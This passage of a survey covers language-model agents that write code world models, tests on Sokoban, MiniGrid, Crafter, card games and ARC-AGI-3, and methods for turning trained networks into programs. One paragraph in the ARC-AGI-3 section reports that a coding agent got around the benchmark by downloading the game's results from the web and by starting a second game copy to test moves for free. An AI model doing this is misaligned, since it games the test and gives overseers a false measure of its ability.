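4. The agent checks whether the program allows some route from the start of the episode to a reward. If there is none, GPT-4 revises the code again.
5. The agent plans with the program and acts, with a 5% chance of a random action instead. It returns to the repairs whenever a new record contradicts the program.

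Step 3, replay verification, requires that *T*(*s*, *a*) = *s*′ for every recorded state *s*, action *a* and next state *s*′, and that *R* match the recorded rewards. Step 4 adds a condition that Tang and colleagues call optimism under uncertainty. According to *T*, some sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ must lead from the starting state *s*₀ to a state in which *R* gives a positive reward and ends the episode.

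Suppose the agent in the room with the key has never seen the door open. A program in which the door never opens fits all the agent's records, but step 4 rejects it. GPT-4 must write a rule under which the door can open, which the agent then tries. If the rule lets anyone open the door, the agent walks straight there, fails, and learns that opening it requires something more. A score based on length and fit would never have prompted this informative attempt.

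But GPT-4's training text mentions many keys and doors, so its first program may already require the key. The agent would then pick up the key, open the door and get its reward without checking whether it needed the key. Optimism makes the agent explore until it can reach its goal. Beyond that, only occasional random actions would test its rules.

Repairs produce a growing set of programs, and the agent must decide which one to repair next. Tang and colleagues treat each choice as a gamble with an uncertain payoff. A program that explains a fraction *h* of the records starts with a beta distribution, which is a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 1 + 5*h* and 1 + 5(1 − *h*). The estimated chance that a repair will succeed is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. This is 4/7, or 57%, for a program that explains 60% of the records, and 50% for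 one that explains half. Each failed repair adds 1 to the second parameter, so two failures lower the first program's chance to 4/9, or 44%. The agent draws a random value from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw, so it usually picks the program with the best estimated chance but sometimes tries another. With this method, GPT-4 produced working programs of more than 150 lines.

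Tang and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban, a 1982 puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It wrote its world model from its first 50 actions, using about $15 of calls to GPT-4, and the same program then worked on levels with more boxes. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The comparison is tilted in WorldCoder's favour because GPT-4 had almost certainly read descriptions of Sokoban, while the network started with no knowledge. But a language model with the same knowledge solved only 15% of the basic levels when it used ReAct, a method in which the model reasons in words before each move.

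Experiments in MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with keys, doors and balls, tested whether the agent could reuse its programs. The agent played five of these worlds in turn. It needed some more experience to extend its code when a world added new objects, but it could pursue a new goal at once if nothing else was new, because step 4 forced GPT-4 to write a reward function under which the goal was reachable. Asking GPT-4 for a new reward function without this requirement worked much less well. When the agent started afresh in each world, it solved the harder ones only with the optimism condition.

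WorldCoder could not solve Sokoban levels with five or more boxes. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planner, because the number of possible action sequences grows so fast. Ahmed and colleagues address this problem in TheoryCoder, which plans at two levels. The agent first makes a rough plan from general operations such as "move to" and "push to", then searches for the steps that carry out each part, using Python written by a language model to predict what each step will do. In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around, TheoryCoder did much better than language models that planned directly. However, people supplied the general operations that made the planning manageable, so the agent did not have to discover them.

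### A tree search over programs

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach developed at about the same time. The system, GIF-MCTS, receives ten recorded runs of at most 100 steps each instead of exploring the environment itself. In most environments, half of the runs come from random actions and half from moderately successful play. The system also receives a written description of the environment, taken from the documentation for human users. It must then fill in a Python class with a `step` function that returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

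The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of options by mostly extending branches that have done well while still trying less explored ones. Each node is a complete program, and the language model can extend the tree in three ways. It can keep a program's opening lines and rewrite the rest, with two more lines fixed at each level of the tree. It can revise the whole program after seeing a wrong prediction. If the program crashes, the model can try up to three times to fix the error. During these attempts the program gets a temporary score, because a score of zero would make the search abandon code that may need only a small correction.

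Dainese and colleagues compared this search with their own version of WorldCoder's search on 18 environments. They measured how accurately each program predicted the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, giving the three equal weight. They also used each program for planning and scaled the result so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches the same planner using the real environment.

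| Language model and number of calls | Search | Accuracy, discrete actions | Planning, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Planning, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3, 50 calls | WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

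The type of environment mattered much more than the search. Discrete actions are choices such as "left" or "right", while continuous actions are quantities such as the force on a joint of a simulated body. Even an accuracy of 0.40 overstates how well a program predicts, because where episodes seldom end, a program can get almost a third of the score by always predicting that the episode will continue. Given the same ten runs, a conventional reinforcement learning method called CQL did better than the programs on continuous control and worse on discrete actions.

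Planning scores were also lower than accuracy throughout. Dainese and colleagues trace much of the gap to the ends of episodes, which are rare in the records. A program can predict every ordinary step correctly but miss the one that wins the game, which leaves the planner without a goal. In a simplified version of a monster-fighting game, GPT-4 Turbo's program reached an accuracy of 0.71 after ten calls but a planning score of only 0.31. After 50 calls, both were perfect. The researchers had never published this version of the game, so the model could not have copied its code from training data.

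A finished program also takes far less computation to run than a language model. Dainese and colleagues found that their programs made predictions between ten thousand and a million times faster, which matters for a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move.

### Many small programs instead of one

A single program becomes hard to repair as the world grows, since a change that fixes one rule can break another. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, divide the world model into many small programs, which they call experts. Each expert gives probabilities for what will happen next, and the system combines them by multiplication:

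*p*(*v*) ∝ *p*₁(*v*)^θ₁ × *p*₂(*v*)^θ₂ × …

Here *v* is a possible outcome, *p*₁ is the first expert's probability for it, and θ₁ is that expert's weight. Suppose one expert gives a creature an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put, while another gives 40% and 60%. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, the combined chance of moving left is 77%. An expert with a weight of 0 has no influence. An algorithm fits the weights to the data, as in a neural network, but each weight belongs to a program that people can read.

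PoE-World learned two Atari games, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Montezuma's Revenge* is very difficult for reinforcement learning because the player must do many things correctly before scoring. PoE-World started from a brief demonstration that never earned a positive reward, but its agent was the only one in the comparison to earn one. The agent also earned one in a version with the same kinds of objects in a new arrangement, which suggests that the programs described how the objects behaved and not just where they had been. A neural network that practised inside the program before playing the real game then learned faster.

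These results depended on a good deal of preparation. The agent worked from a list of objects rather than the screen image, and the researchers corrected the object detector by hand for both games. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) add in *One Life to Learn* that PoE-World used more than 30 separate program writers, with instructions suited to kinds of behaviour that people had identified in advance.

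### Chance events and a single life

Khan and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a more varied world from a single episode, without rewards or those instructions. Their system, OneLife, plays a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. A deterministic program cannot reproduce records of this game, because the same situation can have different outcomes.

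A language model explores until the player dies, which takes about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random actions. The model is told that such games tend to have hostile creatures, raw materials and craftable items, but it isn't told the rules. Afterwards, OneLife goes through the recording and lists what changed at each step. For each change, a language model writes one or more small laws. A law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives the possible new values of the things it governs. In one example from the paper, the law applies when the player faces stone and has a pickaxe, and its effect is to add one stone to the inventory.

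OneLife combines the laws by weighted multiplication, as PoE-World does, but each law counts only towards the parts of the state it predicts. If a zombie moves while the player is mining, the result changes the weights of the laws about zombies but not the weight of the mining law. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, so laws that are often wrong lose influence. Two conflicting laws that are each right some of the time can together describe a random event. For example, the model wrote one law in which skeletons stand still and another in which they wander.

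Khan and colleagues tested each world model on sets of 7 to 11 candidate next states, one true and the rest breaking the game's rules, and checked which candidate the model gave the highest probability. They also counted how many corrections a predicted state needed to match the real one.

| World model | True state ranked first | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 27.2 |
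| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no weighting | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

OneLife did best at picking out the true state, but it still failed more than four times in five. Fitting the weights helped it pick out the true state but made almost no difference to the number of corrections. WorldCoder's score of zero is unsurprising because it writes a single program that assumes nothing happens by chance.

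The researchers also used the world model to compare plans. For each of three tasks, they wrote a good plan and a poor one and simulated both. For example, a player could make a sword before fighting two zombies or attack them immediately. OneLife's simulations ranked the better plan higher in all three tasks, which took up to about 30 steps. This is encouraging, but random guessing would pick the better plan all three times with a probability of one in eight, and the test did not require the agent to come up with plans.

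A sensible-looking law can still leave out a condition. The printed law for making a stone pickaxe requires wood and stone but not a nearby crafting table, which the game also requires. As with the door and the key, the omission does not show in the records if the player only ever tried to make the pickaxe beside a table, and the agent has few chances to correct it in a single life. Khan and colleagues report that the exploring model often failed to find out what advanced items required and forgot things it had already learned.

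### Planning in games with hidden cards

Card games pose another difficulty, because the state includes cards that a player cannot see. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, studied ten two-player games, five of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games so that the language model could not have seen code for them. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the full rules in English and records of five matches played with random moves. It then wrote a program to fit OpenSpiel, a standard interface for game software. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that such a program needs, which give the next state, the legal moves, the player whose turn it is, the final rewards and what each player can see.

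Lehrach and colleagues turned every recorded move into a set of tests and had Gemini repair the program until it passed them all or they had called Gemini 500 times. In the five games without hidden information, the programs passed every test after an average of 2 to 17 calls, depending on the game. The researchers then checked the programs on 10,000 moves from other matches. The backgammon programs were right 99.93% of the time, and the others made no mistakes.

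The agent chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating 1,000 continuations per move. It played 100 games from each side against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly from the same rules and records. It also played against the same planner using the real game code. In the table, the number before each slash is for going first, and the number after it is for going second.

| Game | Wins against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins against the planner with the real code |
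|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 8 / 7 |
| Connect four | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 | 69 / 28 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 37 |
| Generalized chess | 100 / 100 | 92 / 97 | 18 / 49 |

Gemini forfeited whenever it failed to give a legal move. The results in backgammon and chess therefore show mainly that the program kept track of the legal moves and Gemini did not. Connect four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that planning with the program improved play. Nearly every game of ordinary tic-tac-toe was a draw.

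Lehrach and colleagues describe the agent and the planner with the real code as evenly matched, which is roughly true of four games. In backgammon, however, the agent lost more than 90% of the time, although its programs were almost always right. The rare errors may have led its planner to choose bad moves, but the scores alone cannot establish this. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that accuracy on randomly played games does not guarantee that a program is good enough to play with, because random players seldom reach the situations in which unusual rules apply, while a planner's search may lead directly to them.

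To plan with hidden cards, the agent must consider what those cards might be. In a game with a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king knows that the opponent has one of the other two. The planner therefore simulates some games in which the opponent has the queen and others in which the opponent has the jack, and must then choose a move without knowing which card the opponent has. Real games have far too many possibilities to list, so Gemini also wrote an inference function that proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The agent runs that history through the world model. If the result matches everything the player has seen, the history is possible, but this check cannot show how likely it is.

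In one set of experiments, the training records revealed the hidden cards afterwards. For four of the five games, the resulting programs were right on 98 to 100% of new moves. The program for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, remained at about 75% even after 500 calls (the paper's text says 79%). The gin rummy agent won nearly every game against Gemini, but only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of them. It lost slightly on average against random play, and it forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the real code. Lehrach and colleagues still count gin rummy among the nine games in which their method matched or beat Gemini. The exception was Hand of War, a card game they invented.

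In a harder set of experiments, the training records contained only what one player could see. The agent could no longer check the hidden states directly, so it tested whether the inference function and the world model together reproduced the player's observations. A program could pass this test by inventing hidden events unrelated to the real game, and only the written rules and the interface discourage this. In a bargaining game, the programs reproduced all the training observations but only 67% of new ones. They reproduced 97% of new observations in Leduc poker, a small version of poker, and 10% in gin rummy. Even so, the agents mostly did as well against Gemini as they had in the earlier experiments.

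### Scoring a program by what the agent sees

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pinductor, a system for environments where an agent faces both chance and hidden information. A language model writes code for the possible starting states, the effects of actions, what the agent will see and the rewards. The records never include the real states, so Pinductor scores a program by how well it predicts the observations.

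It does this with a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses about the hidden state at once. Suppose the agent in the room sees only its own square, and the key could be on square 1 or square 3, with half of the guesses for each. The agent walks to square 1 and finds no key. Pinductor runs every guess through the program, compares the predicted view with the real one and gives the guess a weight proportional to exp(−*d*/κ), where *d* measures how different the two views are and a larger κ penalizes differences less. If *d* is 0 for the guesses with the key on square 3 and 2 for the others, and κ is 1, Pinductor now gives square 3 a probability of 88%. It repeats this at each step and adds up the average logarithm of the fit. A program gets a high score if the views it predicts from its guesses keep matching what the agent sees.

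This score tolerates small errors, whereas Lehrach and colleagues require the observations to match exactly. A nearly correct program can therefore get credit, which gives the language model something to improve on. The model is also shown the worst predictions and the situations in which earlier versions of the program disagreed. However, people have to decide what counts as a small difference. For MiniGrid, the researchers defined *d* from the visible squares, the agent's direction and the object it carries. The score also doesn't count errors about rewards, except in Minesweeper, where the researchers added a term for them.

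Six and colleagues tested Pinductor on five MiniGrid tasks, a block-stacking world and three levels of Minesweeper. It started with ten runs that people had collected to cover the informative parts of each task, and added its own experience as it played. It performed about as well as POMDP Coder, an earlier system that is given the hidden states after each episode. It was also competitive with neural agents, including DreamerV3, that had played 330 times as many episodes. Its performance fell when the researchers withheld information about what things in the environment meant. Much of its efficiency therefore came from the language model's prior knowledge.

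### What people supplied, and where the first premise holds

All these systems received part of the solution in advance.

| System | Experience | Description of the state | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Its own actions, 50 in Sokoban | Objects with names and positions | Goal in English |
| GIF-MCTS | Ten recorded runs | Variables in a set order | Written description, code interface |
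| PoE-World | Brief demonstrations and its own play | Objects from a hand-corrected detector | Instructions for expected kinds of behaviour |
| OneLife | One episode, about 400 steps | Complete game state, with functions for finding nearby things | Hints about the type of game |
| Lehrach and colleagues' agent | Five random games | Standard game interface | Full rules, and in some tests the hidden cards |
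| Pinductor | Ten chosen runs and its own play | Named fields for states, actions and observations | Task description, measure of difference between views |

The state descriptions may be the largest contribution. Before the agent has tried a door, a language model can infer from a field called `locked` that locking exists and probably involves keys. A robot with a camera would first have to work out that its image contains a door. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a trained object detector, which would put part of the agent's knowledge back into a neural network. Other researchers combine programs with video models, as in *Code World Model* (2026), where code tracks the state of the world and a video model draws it.

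There is now good evidence for the first premise, that learners can find programs which predict new moves as well as recorded ones, in small worlds with discrete actions, fixed rules and a complete, labelled description of the state. A few dozen to a thousand recorded steps were enough, and the board-game programs made almost no mistakes on new moves. But the best results come from agents that had read the rules, so they are evidence of translating English into code as much as of learning from experience. WorldCoder provides more direct evidence of learning from experience because it had to learn the rules by acting, although GPT-4 may already have known something about the games.

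Pinductor and the card games extend this to some worlds with hidden information. The evidence is weaker for a world as varied as Crafter, and the programs for continuous control were poor. Those control results come from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so newer models may well do better, but a stronger model would still need informative experience. Most of these agents learned from random play, from runs that people selected or from a language model's unreliable exploration. WorldCoder chooses actions that test its program, but mainly to reach a reward, so it may never discover a mistake in a rule that does not affect its current goal.

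## Whether keeping a program makes an agent perform better

WorldCoder and similar agents usually received a labelled description of the state, and many also knew the goal or the rules. They might have done as well with notes in English, so their results do not settle whether a capable agent gains anything by keeping its knowledge in a program. In 2026, Rodionov tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which agents receive no labels, rules or goals. He gave one agent four different sets of instructions for recording what it learned.

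### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs competitions on the grid puzzles that SOAR tried to solve, released the games in March 2026. Its report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and on each turn presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. The designers left out words, numbers and pictures of familiar objects, so the player gets no hints like a field called `locked` about how a game works.

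They also used program length to keep the games distinct. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and compares the number of actions an agent needs for each level with the number people needed when they first played it. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the human number on only the first level and gets no further scores 4.76, and an agent that matches it on the first four and gets no further scores 47.62. Thinking and running code do not count as actions, so an agent with an accurate program of the game can test thousands of plans without lowering its score. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

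ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at how two language models failed. The staff wrote down the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 attempts, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but drew no general rule from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and then pour to copy a pattern on the screen. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout.

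In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered. A program containing the teleporting rule might have reproduced the whole first level, but on the second level the program's predictions would have stopped matching the screen, giving the agent a definite reason to revise the rule.

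### A Python model of each game

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps such a program. It uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which starts each game with an empty Python template and fills in four parts: a function that reconstructs the starting state from the first screen, an engine that applies an action to the state, a renderer that draws the state as a grid, and a planner.

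Replay verification then tests the first three parts together. With *o* for a recorded screen, *a* for a recorded action and *s* for the program's own state, the program must satisfy

*s*₀ = reconstruct(*o*₀),  *s*ₜ₊₁ = engine(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),  render(*s*ₜ) = *o*ₜ for every recorded step *t*.

WorldCoder tested each recorded move separately, starting from the true state. Rodionov's agent never sees the true state, so its program has to keep track of the state from the first screen onward. Suppose the room with the key appears as a row of coloured cells that looks the same whether or not the agent holds the key. The agent tries the door without the key and fails, then tries with the key and succeeds. A program without a variable for holding the key would predict the same result both times, so it would get one of them wrong and fail the replay.

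The agent also receives regular prompts to simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. This resembles the principle of minimum description length, but nobody measures the program's length. The agent can act through a plan executor, which runs a plan in the program and the real game side by side and stops when the two screens differ.

With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. The results varied a good deal, and GPT-5.4 did better on some games, including one where it scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Service outages and usage limits also cut some runs short. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model early and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

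Rodionov had to discard some earlier runs because the agent had found ways around the test. In one, it appears to have downloaded a record of the game's results from the web. In another, it apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without using up actions. He then removed the game's name from everything the agent could see, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies.

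### Four ways of keeping what the agent learned

The first agent combined a program, simplification and verification, so its score could not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. He rebuilt the agent in four variants:

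- The textual variant keeps a description of the game in English.
- The executable variant keeps the description and a program, organised however the agent likes.
- The simplification variant also receives the prompts to simplify.
- The verification variant also receives the fixed template, the replay programs and instructions to run them after every change.

Each variant played each public game once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5, at high and xhigh reasoning effort. The table gives the average score, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets.

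| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

Keeping a program did not reliably improve scores on its own. With GPT-5.5, the executable variant scored lower than the textual one at both settings, by 7.69 and 2.81 points. Rodionov thinks writing an unconstrained simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplifying the program raised the score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest. This may be because an agent that barely understands a game can damage a partly correct program by reorganising it.

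The verification variant scored highest in every setting, beating the runner-up by 0.62 to 6.79 points. But it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the textual variant, measured in tokens (short pieces of text) weighted by price. A better model and more reasoning made a larger difference, raising the average score across the four variants from 34.36 with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort to 72.52 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh.

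Each game was run only once, so luck affects the scores. A single game can contribute up to 4 points to the average, which is more than some of the gaps in the table. The verification variant scored 100 on one game with the weaker model but only 4.76 on the same game with GPT-5.5 at xhigh. In the latter setting, it beat the textual variant on ten games, lost on ten and tied on five. The verification variant's first place in all four settings is stronger evidence than its margin in any one of them. If the four variants were equally good and the settings independent, it would come first in every setting only once in 256 times.

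Rodionov then compared the textual and verification variants using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. He gave both variants a faster game client and an extra prompt to reconsider after repeated failures, so the scores below can be compared with each other but not with those above. The benchmark's human baseline for completing all the levels is 17,135 actions. Rodionov reports total actions only for runs that completed every level.

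| Effort and variant | Score | Unsolved levels | Actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh, textual | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32.32 |
| xhigh, verification | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| max, textual | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| max, verification | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At maximum effort, the textual variant completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than people, so the agent did not need a permanent program to finish the games efficiently. The verification variant still scored higher, and it completed every level at the lower effort, which the textual variant did not.

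All four variants could run Python, and the textual variant could write short scripts and reuse them later in the conversation. The ablation therefore measures the effect of requiring an agent to maintain a program, but does not show how an agent would perform without code. The verification variant's lead cannot be attributed to replay alone, because that variant also received templates and helper programs. Rodionov did not test verification without simplification.

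The models may also have known the games already. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, and hiding a game's name does not stop a model from recognising its screens. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, when given the earlier grid puzzles, used their standard numbering of colours although nobody had mentioned the benchmark or the numbering. Rodionov had no access to the hidden games, so his near-perfect scores apply only to the public set, which the designers made easier.

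### Exploration and notes beside the code

A program can only record what the agent has found out, so its value also depends on how well the agent explores. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that combines a Python model with English notes and a table of uncertain effects. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the agent scored 78.4% on the public games, while Claude alone scored 1.5%. Without the table, the agent scored 58.2%.

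The table groups the agent's records by type of object, action and circumstances. Suppose the agent in the room has tried to open the door three times, failing twice and succeeding once. The games contain no chance events, so mixed results mean that the agent has missed a relevant difference. It looks for one that separates the results, such as whether it held the key. Each resulting group then gets a priority for further testing of

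1 − *k*/(1 + *n*)

where *n* is the number of attempts and *k* is how often the commonest result occurred. The two failures without the key give 1/3, and the single success with it gives 1/2, so the agent has more reason to test the door again with the key.

The 20-point loss without this table is larger than any difference between variants in Rodionov's ablation, but the two studies used different models and the averages have standard errors of 6 to 8 points. Courtis and colleagues also tested removing the English notes on one demanding game, and the agent needed more actions, more rounds of programming and more text in the early stages. Notes can hold a half-formed explanation or an unanswered question, while a program that predicts the next state must return one answer. Rodionov's executable variants all kept notes too, so his ablation does not test whether a program can replace them.

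### Memory outside a program

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model remembers between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large gain from changing only the model's memory. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long conversations. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

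The same model scored 95.97% as Rodionov's textual agent and 98.77% with a program and verification. His agents also had files, Python and instructions to build a model of the game, so we cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the gain. But most of the gain came before he required the agent to maintain a program.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on a semi-private set of games, whose contents it does not release to the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also cost less (about $19,000, compared with $26,000).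 Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

Neither harness requires a program, so an agent can master these games without one. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Because these games are hidden, the result is better evidence of learning something new than Rodionov's scores on public games.

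Astra's visible notes used a code-like shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with the screen. ARC Prize did not test how much these programs contributed to the score.

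### The record that an agent leaves

A program may be worth keeping even if it does not raise the agent's score, because people can inspect it afterwards. Astra's best result left little to inspect, since ARC Prize could not see the reasoning the model carried from move to move. Astra's notes in the Standard harness are visible, but a reader has to learn the shorthand and cannot run them.

Rodionov's textual variant leaves much more to read, with a description of each game, a log of its hypotheses and a report on every completed level. But English can be vague. "The key opens the door" doesn't specify whether the agent can use the key again. A program has to specify this, and replay can test whether it is right if the agent has tried reusing the key. When the verification variant's program gets a small part of the screen wrong, the agent may patch the picture temporarily, but the replay program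 then prints a warning, so a reader can find places where the agent knew its explanation was incomplete.

Keeping this record takes more computation, but it did not lower the average score in any of Rodionov's comparisons between the verification and textual variants. The plain executable variant also produced a program, but it scored lower in three of the four settings, and its program did not have to be tested against the recorded screens.

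Even a verified program may not explain why the agent acted as it did. Rodionov instructed the verification variant to plan with its program, but his controller did not check that it had. The model could choose a move through its own reasoning without using the program, even if the program predicted the game perfectly. If every action had to pass through the planner and the plan executor, the program would at least have produced the moves, but the reasons the model wrote it that way would still be in the model's weights.

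## Turning a trained network into a program

When an agent writes a program about its environment, its own weights remain as unreadable as before. In Tegmark and Omohundro's extraction route, a separate system or person translates the trained network itself into a program. Researchers tried this long before language models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the 1990s that converted recurrent networks into finite state machines, which list a system's possible states and the inputs that move it from one to another.

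### Copying the answers or recovering the algorithm

A translation can preserve only a network's outputs, or it can also preserve the steps that produce them. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, give a case where these differ. Their network receives a number *x* at each step and must give an answer *y* that follows a simplified law for a weight on a spring. It usually learned the formula

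*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂ + *x*ₜ

When the researchers hid the two previous answers from it, the network learned another formula:

*y*ₜ = −*y*ₜ₋₃ + *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁

The original formula also holds one step earlier, so *y*ₜ₋₁ equals *y*ₜ₋₂ − *y*ₜ₋₃ + *x*ₜ₋₁. Substituting this for *y*ₜ₋₁ gives the other formula, so the two agree on every input. If every *x* is 1 and all earlier values are 0, both give 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and then repeat.

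To tell the two formulas apart, we have to interfere with the calculation. Suppose we change the third answer from 2 to 3 and let both formulas continue. The usual one now gives 2 for the fourth answer, while the other still gives 1, because it doesn't use the third answer until the sixth step. Researchers can use the same kind of test to check whether a translation is faithful.

### Programs copied from behaviour

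The simplest translations ignore what happens inside the network. In the room with the key, an analyst could record which action a trained network takes in each situation and fit a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "does the agent have the key?", that ends in an action. In a larger game, the tree will make mistakes that lead to situations the network never gets into, which the records don't cover. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, addresses this by running the tree in the game, adding to the records the action the network would have taken in each situation the tree reached, and fitting a new tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do the most harm. For a toy version of *Pong*, the method produced a tree that the researchers could prove never loses.

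In the same year, Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which searches a domain-specific language for a short program that acts like a trained network. In a car-racing simulator, its programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and did better on unfamiliar tracks. Both methods can produce a useful controller, but they don't show how the network makes its decisions, because they use only the decisions themselves.

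### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a method called MIPS that does look inside. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. With *x* for the input, *h* for the hidden state and *y* for the output, such a network computes

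*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ),  *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ)

where *f* and *g* are small neural networks. One of the tasks was to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at every step.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains networks of increasing size until one gets every answer right on a test of 65,536 examples, then works back towards smaller ones. The smallest network for recalling the number from *k* steps earlier had *k* + 1 numbers in its hidden state, just enough to store the current number and the previous *k*.

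MIPS next simplifies the weights. If we multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix *A* and adjust the weights to compensate, the network's outputs stay the same. MIPS uses such transformations to make the parts of the hidden state interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

Simplification changes the final program a lot. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS without simplification produced a program whose variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, with updates such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. Algebra shows that the two programs always return the same sum. The variables in the unsimplified program are mixtures of the same five numbers, with constants added.

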